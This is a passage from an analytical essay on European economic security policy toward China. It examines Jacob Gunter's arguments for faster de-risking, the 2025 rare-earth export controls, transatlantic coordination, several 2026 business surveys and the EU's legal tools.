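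According to Arcesati, China used its hold on critical raw materials in spring 2025 to make Washington soften restrictions on chip-design software, jet engines and some AI chips. In June, European car-parts suppliers reported that production lines were shutting down for lack of rare earths, according to MERICS's *China's multi-purpose export controls*, although access later improved. In October, China claimed jurisdiction over potentially any product in the world that contained its rare earths or was made with related Chinese technology. These events soon bore out Gunter's warning about timing, but his reassurance about refineries held up less well, because a refinery takes far longer to build than a factory's stock of magnets lasts.

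### Where Gunter stands on working with Washington

Gunter's call for export controls is brief. He and Groenewegen-Lau expect open markets to still make sense in less sensitive sectors. For strategic technologies, they do not name products to control, discuss whether Brussels or national governments should decide, or explain how closely Europe should follow American control lists.

They want to limit flows of technology to China that could undermine Europe's core industries, but the dual-use regulation allows national control lists only on grounds of public security or human rights. A government could control a chip-making machine because of its military uses, but not simply to preserve a European company's lead over Chinese competitors. China's civilian system does allow controls for that purpose, and a European equivalent would probably need new legislation.

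Gunter has made a much fuller case for cooperation with the United States on imports. In a February 2025 chapter for Bartsch and colleagues, he and François Chimits argued for joint action against Chinese overcapacity. China's trade surplus reached $992 billion in 2024. Gunter and Chimits put China's annual state support for production at 2 to 5 per cent of GDP, compared with at most 0.5 per cent in OECD countries.

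A tariff protects companies only in their home market, and many European and American companies also depend on sales elsewhere. The EU and the United States each account for about 15 per cent of the world economy, adjusted for price differences. Chimits and Gunter reasoned that if both restricted the same subsidised Chinese goods, their companies would have a market twice as large that was free from the distortion subsidies cause. Beijing would also gain less from its subsidies, because most of the potential demand for the advanced products it favours is in these two markets, and it might then become more willing to negotiate.

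The United States and the EU were already acting on different grounds. Washington usually cited national security, which let it impose high tariffs with relatively little proof. The EU had to demonstrate a specific distortion and set its duties to match. It added 8 to 35 per cent to its tariff on Chinese electric cars, compared with an American levy of 100 per cent. Chimits and Gunter therefore recommended separate but coordinated measures in sectors where interests overlapped, such as steel, aluminium and older types of chip.

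The proposal depended on an American government willing to treat Europe as a partner. On 2 April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on most of the world, including the EU. When Table.Media asked Gunter four days later what Europe should do, he suggested higher tariffs on Chinese goods and more trade agreements with other countries. He also suggested "matchmaking", in which the EU could restrict Chinese textiles to help Indonesian exporters and Indonesia could restrict Chinese electric cars to help European ones. He did not mention coordination with Washington. Later that month he discussed Europe's options in the MERICS podcast *The China-US trade war and implications for the EU, with Jacob Gunter*, but its published summary does not include his advice. He is not known to have publicly supported or opposed aligning European export controls with American ones.

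### Alignment or a separate European policy

Gunter's colleagues Arcesati and Hmaidi want Europe to cooperate with the United States but form its own judgement first. They ask the US government to separate its security aims from its commercial ones and to license exports more consistently. They ask European governments to build technical expertise, coordinate their controls and negotiate together, since the EU has more leverage than even its largest members. They also recommend keeping a transatlantic forum for trade and technology that includes national governments as well as EU institutions.

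In a separate article, *Europe must beef up China intelligence or accept US bullying*, Arcesati suggests an EU technology assessment office and more resources for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. MERICS had called Europe "divided and reactive" on dual-use controls in April 2024. WorldECR's *Europe must plug dual-use loopholes* (2024) attributes this criticism to the institute's researchers as a group, so it is not evidence of Gunter's own view.

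The practical case for alignment is that controls fail if another supplier fills the gap. *New US Export Controls* (2023), published by the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, makes this point about American controls on China, and it applies equally to European ones. Europe also relies on American military protection. In the same Munich collection, Liana Fix and Abigaël Vasselier expected the Trump administration to demand economic alignment on China in return for its contribution to European security. Europe has its own reason to restrict dual-use exports as well. Arcesati notes that in 2024 China sent Russia more than $4 billion worth of the goods the EU considers most sensitive for the war in Ukraine.

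SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, writes that the American chip restrictions aim to limit China's military capabilities and to maintain American technological leadership. Europe shares the first aim much more clearly than the second. Bauer and Pandya (2024) add in *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation and Global Trade* that broad American controls drive foreign companies to look for alternatives and could weaken Western technology as a whole. This objection is most persuasive where other suppliers exist, and less so for ASML's machines, which have no equal substitute.

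A stronger objection comes from 2025, when Washington relaxed some of its restrictions under Chinese pressure. A European government that had copied those restrictions could have suffered retaliation for a policy that the Americans then traded away. But the United States has also continued to extend its controls, with a rule in November 2026 on chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies.

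A separate European policy would let governments decide which controls they want for their own reasons and bargain over the rest, though it could not free companies from American law. The main obstacle is the member states. In MERICS's *Export controls and the US-China tech war* (2020), Noah Barkin urged them to consider giving the Commission a broader mandate. The 2021 regulation, which left licensing to the member states, took five years of difficult negotiations, according to ECFR's *The power of control*.

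Governments defend this arrangement as a matter of national security, but the law does not clearly support them. The Commission points to two 1995 judgments in which the European Court of Justice held that restrictions on dual-use exports belong to the EU's common commercial policy, even when they have security aims. The resistance is therefore largely political. Commercial interests also contribute, since a country that sells many aircraft to China has little reason to let others decide on its licences.

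Arcesati takes this weakness into account in her response to the Chinese controls. She rejects using tighter European export controls as a bargaining chip, because they would invite more retaliation and the member states would struggle to agree on them. She also rejects loosening controls in return for rare earths, because Europe would be trading security for supplies and American rules would still apply to many of the goods. Beijing would probably ask first for ASML's deep ultraviolet machines.

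Arcesati would instead use the Anti-Coercion Instrument to threaten Chinese companies' access to the European market through duties, quotas and import licences. Chimits and Gunter's approach also relies on the value of that market to China. Her proposal is more realistic than a common licensing policy because the Commission already has strong powers over imports, although it would still need the backing of important member states. The instrument also permits export controls in some cases, but Arcesati doubts whether the French government would risk Airbus's sales in China.

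## The case for faster de-risking and what companies reported, 2026

Gunter took a more alarmed tone in a February 2026 piece for Table.Media than in his April 2025 interview with the outlet. Gunter (2026) argued in *Without decisive action, defeatist Europe is heading toward growing dependence on China* that executives and politicians must treat de-risking as radically more urgent. According to Table.Media's summary, he holds that only large investments and changes of course now will spare Europe greater pain later. The outlet published the piece on 8 February and again the next day as *Without decisive action, Europe is heading toward growing dependence on China*, dropping "defeatist" from the headline. Gunter used a similar word himself a month later.

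The March 2026 issue of *China Trends*, a quarterly from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, is titled *Dealing with a Two-Faced China*. François Godement wrote the introduction and an article on Chinese views of the EU, Yurii Poita wrote about China's support for Russia, and Gunter wrote about China's trade surplus and overcapacity.

Gunter's article is a reply to Jian Junbo, who directs a centre for China-EU relations at Fudan University in Shanghai. Jian argued that Chinese exports sell because Chinese industry is efficient, and that Europe should move from interdependence to "mutual embedding", in which the two sides build joint industrial ecosystems. Gunter concedes that Chinese electric cars cost more in Europe than in China, so most of the exports that worry Europe are not dumping. But subsidies can distort a market even when the exporter earns a better margin there. Leaving out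 support for research, he puts Chinese subsidies at 1.59 per cent of GDP, compared with 0.31 per cent in Germany and 0.08 per cent in France. Few of China's more than 120 carmakers make a profit, and local officials keep many of the others in business with subsidies and cheap loans.

Gunter gives two reasons for rejecting mutual embedding. The first is that China can quickly turn a dependency against Europe, while the EU's 27 democracies react slowly. As evidence he cites the "paltry" European measures in the year after China restricted rare earths. He dates the restrictions to April 2024, apparently a slip for 2025. The second is that the balance of dependence is moving in China's favour. China still needs Dutch lithography machines, German machine tools, French measuring equipment and European aircraft parts, but he writes that this list was much longer a decade ago and will probably be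 shorter a decade from now.

MERICS's trade data support Gunter on the direction of dependence. ING's *The cost of resilience in a more fragmented world* cites the institute's database, in which the number of goods for which China depends on the EU fell from 235 to 120 in the two decades to 2022, while reliance on China roughly tripled. Such counts are a poor measure of severity, since one lithography machine may matter more than dozens of ordinary products. Jens Eskelund, the European Chamber's president, told a Berlin conference in July 2026 that European companies were becoming more reliant on China (Huang, 2026, *European firms 'becoming more reliant on China, not less'*).

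Gunter expects much of the relationship with China to keep serving European interests, and he does not want comprehensive decoupling. But he thinks that without decisive action, Europe is choosing "self-fulfilling defeatism" and will become an "appendage" of China's industrial system. He doubts that Europe can reindustrialise by inviting investment from the country driving its deindustrialisation. In the online edition of *Dealing With a Two-Faced China* (2026), the editors summarise his article as a choice between "a more assertive de-risking strategy" and industrial erosion, but the article itself does not specify what decisive action would involve.

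### What companies reported

Gunter had meanwhile been asking companies what they were doing about such risks. He and Cora Jungbluth, Maaike Heijmans and Cordelia Buchanan Ponczek wrote the *European Business Survey* (2026), which BSt Europe published. MERICS developed the survey with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) and the Dutch institute Clingendael. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 228 companies operating in Europe took part, and most questions received about 130 to 150 answers.

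Only a third of respondents discussed economic security at management level at least once a month. The paper presents this as a sign of low awareness, although a company that checks its suppliers thoroughly twice a year may be safer than one that talks about them every month. It is more worrying that only 10 per cent had made concrete preparations for a Taiwan crisis, even though about 81 per cent had felt or expected effects from Russia's war against Ukraine.

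Companies most often limited geopolitical risk by diversifying markets (58 per cent), localising production (34 per cent) and stockpiling critical inputs (31 per cent). These measures do not all reduce dependence on China. A company that localises may be building another factory there for its Chinese customers, as many did in Gunter's earlier reports. More than half of respondents did not plan to reduce their involvement in either China or the United States. American tariffs and import quotas had hurt 66 per cent of respondents, far more than Chinese or EU measures had.

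Asked what the EU should do first, companies chose help over confrontation:

| Priority for EU action | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the single market | 61% |
| Invest in technological innovation | 59% |
| Develop a more coherent industrial policy | 53% |
| Take more assertive measures against China | 18% |
| Take more assertive measures against the United States | 16% |

The four authors recommend targeted protective measures anyway, while acknowledging that some in the business community will disapprove. They also want regular stress tests for strategically important companies and confidential channels for companies and governments to exchange data. These channels might make it easier to collect the information on outbound investment that business associations did not want to report.

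BSt Europe describes the survey as a pilot that is not statistically representative. BusinessEurope, the continent's largest business association, sent the survey to its members, according to FIIA's *European business survey* page (2026), and companies chose whether to answer. Those already interested in geopolitics were probably more likely to do so, in which case European companies as a whole are even less prepared than the results suggest. Even with a random sample of 140 companies, a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points in either direction. The gap between 61 and 18 per cent is much larger than that, but the order of the top three priorities could easily be due to chance. The sample is also too small to compare countries, averaging about five answers per member state. The survey is most useful as a test of the questions and as a baseline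 for a larger one.

Two larger surveys came out in the same month. In a survey of 1,165 companies by the European Investment Bank and the Commission, 64 per cent said they were ready to manage geopolitical risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU report reveals sharp divide in business preparedness for geopolitical risks* (2026). The figure was 73 per cent for large companies and below half for small and medium-sized ones. This is compatible with the 10 per cent prepared for a Taiwan crisis, because it is easier to feel ready in general than to plan for a specific disaster. Companies also reported diversifying both suppliers and markets, according to The Brussels Times' *Geopolitical risks drive EU firms to rethink trade, but barriers persist* (2026). About 20 per cent named compliance with regulations as a major obstacle to trade, which governments could worsen by adding new economic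 security rules.

The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce and industry, found much more support for confrontation. *German companies in competition with China* (2026) draws on responses from 1,325 companies represented on the chambers' committees, collected in July and August 2026. Sixty per cent wanted the EU to reduce strategic dependencies. Fifty-five per cent favoured tougher trade measures to counter distortions of competition, even if their own company suffered, and 37 per cent were against.

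The 18 and 55 per cent figures come from surveys too different to show a change of mind. DIHK surveyed only German companies, more than half of them manufacturers, and its question mentioned unfair competition. Wording alone can make a large difference. When the same companies picked measures from a list, only 31 per cent chose stronger trade defences.

Support was also weakest among companies with investments in China, which have the most to lose. They split 49 to 46 on tougher measures, while 58 per cent of companies with no business there backed them. A company's willingness to accept harm means less if Chinese retaliation would barely affect it.

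### How much should Europe de-risk?

*How to de-risk*, a 2024 paper from the economic think tank Bruegel, argues for concentrating de-risking on a few products. It accepts that companies left to themselves will take too much risk, because they often do not know who supplies their suppliers and because much of the damage from a shortage of a critical part falls on other companies. Governments therefore have a reason to intervene, but they cannot reliably tell which imports are dangerous.

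To illustrate the problem, the brief cites calculations by Isabelle Mejean and Pierre Rousseaux. They start with 378 products for which the EU appears to depend on imports and remove those for which companies tend to change suppliers often, since a lost supplier should be easier to replace. This leaves 105 or 49 products, depending on how strict the test is. If they count only goods used early in production, where a shortage would spread through many supply chains, 21 products remain, and China is the main supplier of 12.

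Rare-earth metals failed one of these tests because supply did not look concentrated enough. The trade data came from 2015 to 2019, and Mejean and Rousseaux urged caution about products with fast-growing demand. A list based only on the statistics would have left out the input that China used as a weapon in 2025. Bruegel kept critical raw materials and semiconductors on its own list by judgement. The other items on the list in Bruegel's *From strategy to doctrine* (2025) are batteries and some pharmaceuticals.

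Bruegel wants a short list because de-risking has drawbacks. Europe would lose some of the gains from specialisation and pay more for its energy transition. It would have fewer foreign suppliers to turn to after a disaster at home. Trading partners might retaliate, and protectionists might use security as an excuse. Member states could also quarrel, since some would gain from de-risking and others would lose.

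Some business leaders told ING that they had alternatives to Chinese inputs, but at a significantly higher price. One chief executive relied almost completely on China for certain inputs because Europe's chemical industry was shrinking. Many respondents to the DIHK survey needed cheap Chinese components or production in China to stay competitive. The state-run newspaper China Daily reported that 75 per cent of respondents to the European Chamber's 2026 confidence survey said their production in China was more efficient than elsewhere. Fast de-risking could therefore weaken some of the companies that Gunter wants to protect from Chinese competition.

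In these texts, Gunter answers the objections only in part. He argues that Europe's leverage shrinks as China replaces European technology, so the same measures will achieve less in ten years. Bruegel could accept that argument for the products on its list. But neither his March article nor the summary of his February piece includes an estimate of the cost of acting or of waiting, and the March article does not specify which goods Europe should stop buying from China.

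The article also combines two problems that need different remedies. A shortage of rare earths can stop a factory, so Europe needs other suppliers or stockpiles. Cheap Chinese cars threaten an industry in which Europe has plenty of capacity, and the usual remedy for that is a tariff or a subsidy. Bruegel's tests for dependency would not detect the second problem. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, takes it as seriously as Gunter does. Its paper *China shock 2.0* calls the EU's product-by-product trade defences too slow and too narrow, and argues that governments must strengthen them or prepare to pay for the social costs of deindustrialisation.

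Bruegel concedes that reducing trade with a big partner across the board may be justified if chronic trade conflict, or one very large conflict, is likely enough. Gunter expects Beijing to keep using dependencies as a weapon, and the events of 2025 make that view more credible. But if he is right, Bruegel's reasoning could lead to a broader separation than he wants, so he would need to explain where de-risking should stop. The survey he co-wrote comes closer to explaining this. It advises companies to identify vulnerable inputs, diversify "where necessary" and stockpile "where critical", but leaves the choice to each company.

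### From strategy to doctrine

In September 2024 von der Leyen asked Maroš Šefčovič, the incoming trade commissioner, to develop an economic security doctrine setting out how the EU would use its tools strategically. According to Bruegel, the 2023 strategy no longer sufficed because it had never clearly defined economic security, had produced more risk assessments than remedies, and had assumed close cooperation with Washington, which was now a possible source of coercion. The Commission presented the new approach in December 2025 in a joint communication, which is not legally binding.

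The legal force of the policy therefore comes from separate measures:

| Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Economic Security Strategy, 2023 | Nobody |
| List of ten critical technology areas for risk assessment, 2023 | Nobody, as it is a recommendation |
| Anti-Coercion Instrument, 2023 | The EU institutions, which must follow its procedure; companies feel it only if the EU retaliates |
| Critical Raw Materials Act, 2024 | Mainly national authorities, which must simplify permits |
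| Net-Zero Industry Act, 2024 | Public buyers, which must diversify purchases of some technologies if one supplier provides over half of EU imports |
| Outbound investment review, 2025 | Nobody, as it is a recommendation |
| Dual-use control list, updated in 2025 and 2026 | Exporters, although member states decide on licences |
| New investment screening regulation, 2026 | Member states, all of which must screen |

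None of these laws limits what a private company may buy from China. The EU has made the most progress on sensitive exports and on foreign investors in Europe. It relies largely on incentives and companies' own judgement to reduce import dependence, Gunter's main worry. By December 2025 the EU had never used its strongest tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and Bruegel thought this reluctance put its credibility in doubt.

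Pressure for faster de-risking grew during 2026. The EU's goods deficit with China had risen from €304.5 billion in 2024 to €359.8 billion in 2025. Šefčovič threatened a wave of trade defence measures unless China bought more from Europe, according to Euractiv's *China muss mehr aus der EU kaufen, um einen Handelskrieg zu vermeiden* (2026). Germany's expert commission on China found that Germany's economic security had worsened since the commission began work, according to ZEW's *China-Kommission legt ersten Halbjahresbericht vor*.

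In October France and Germany called for a rapid-response measure against countries that use trade as a weapon, in a non-paper (an informal discussion document) described in Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). Who would pay was still undecided in November. CEPS's *The EU needs its trusted industrial partners to share the cost* (2026) predicted that companies, regions and member states would bear the cost, and recommended partnerships with other middle powers to share it. Which countries would qualify depended on the Commission's Industrial Accelerator Act.
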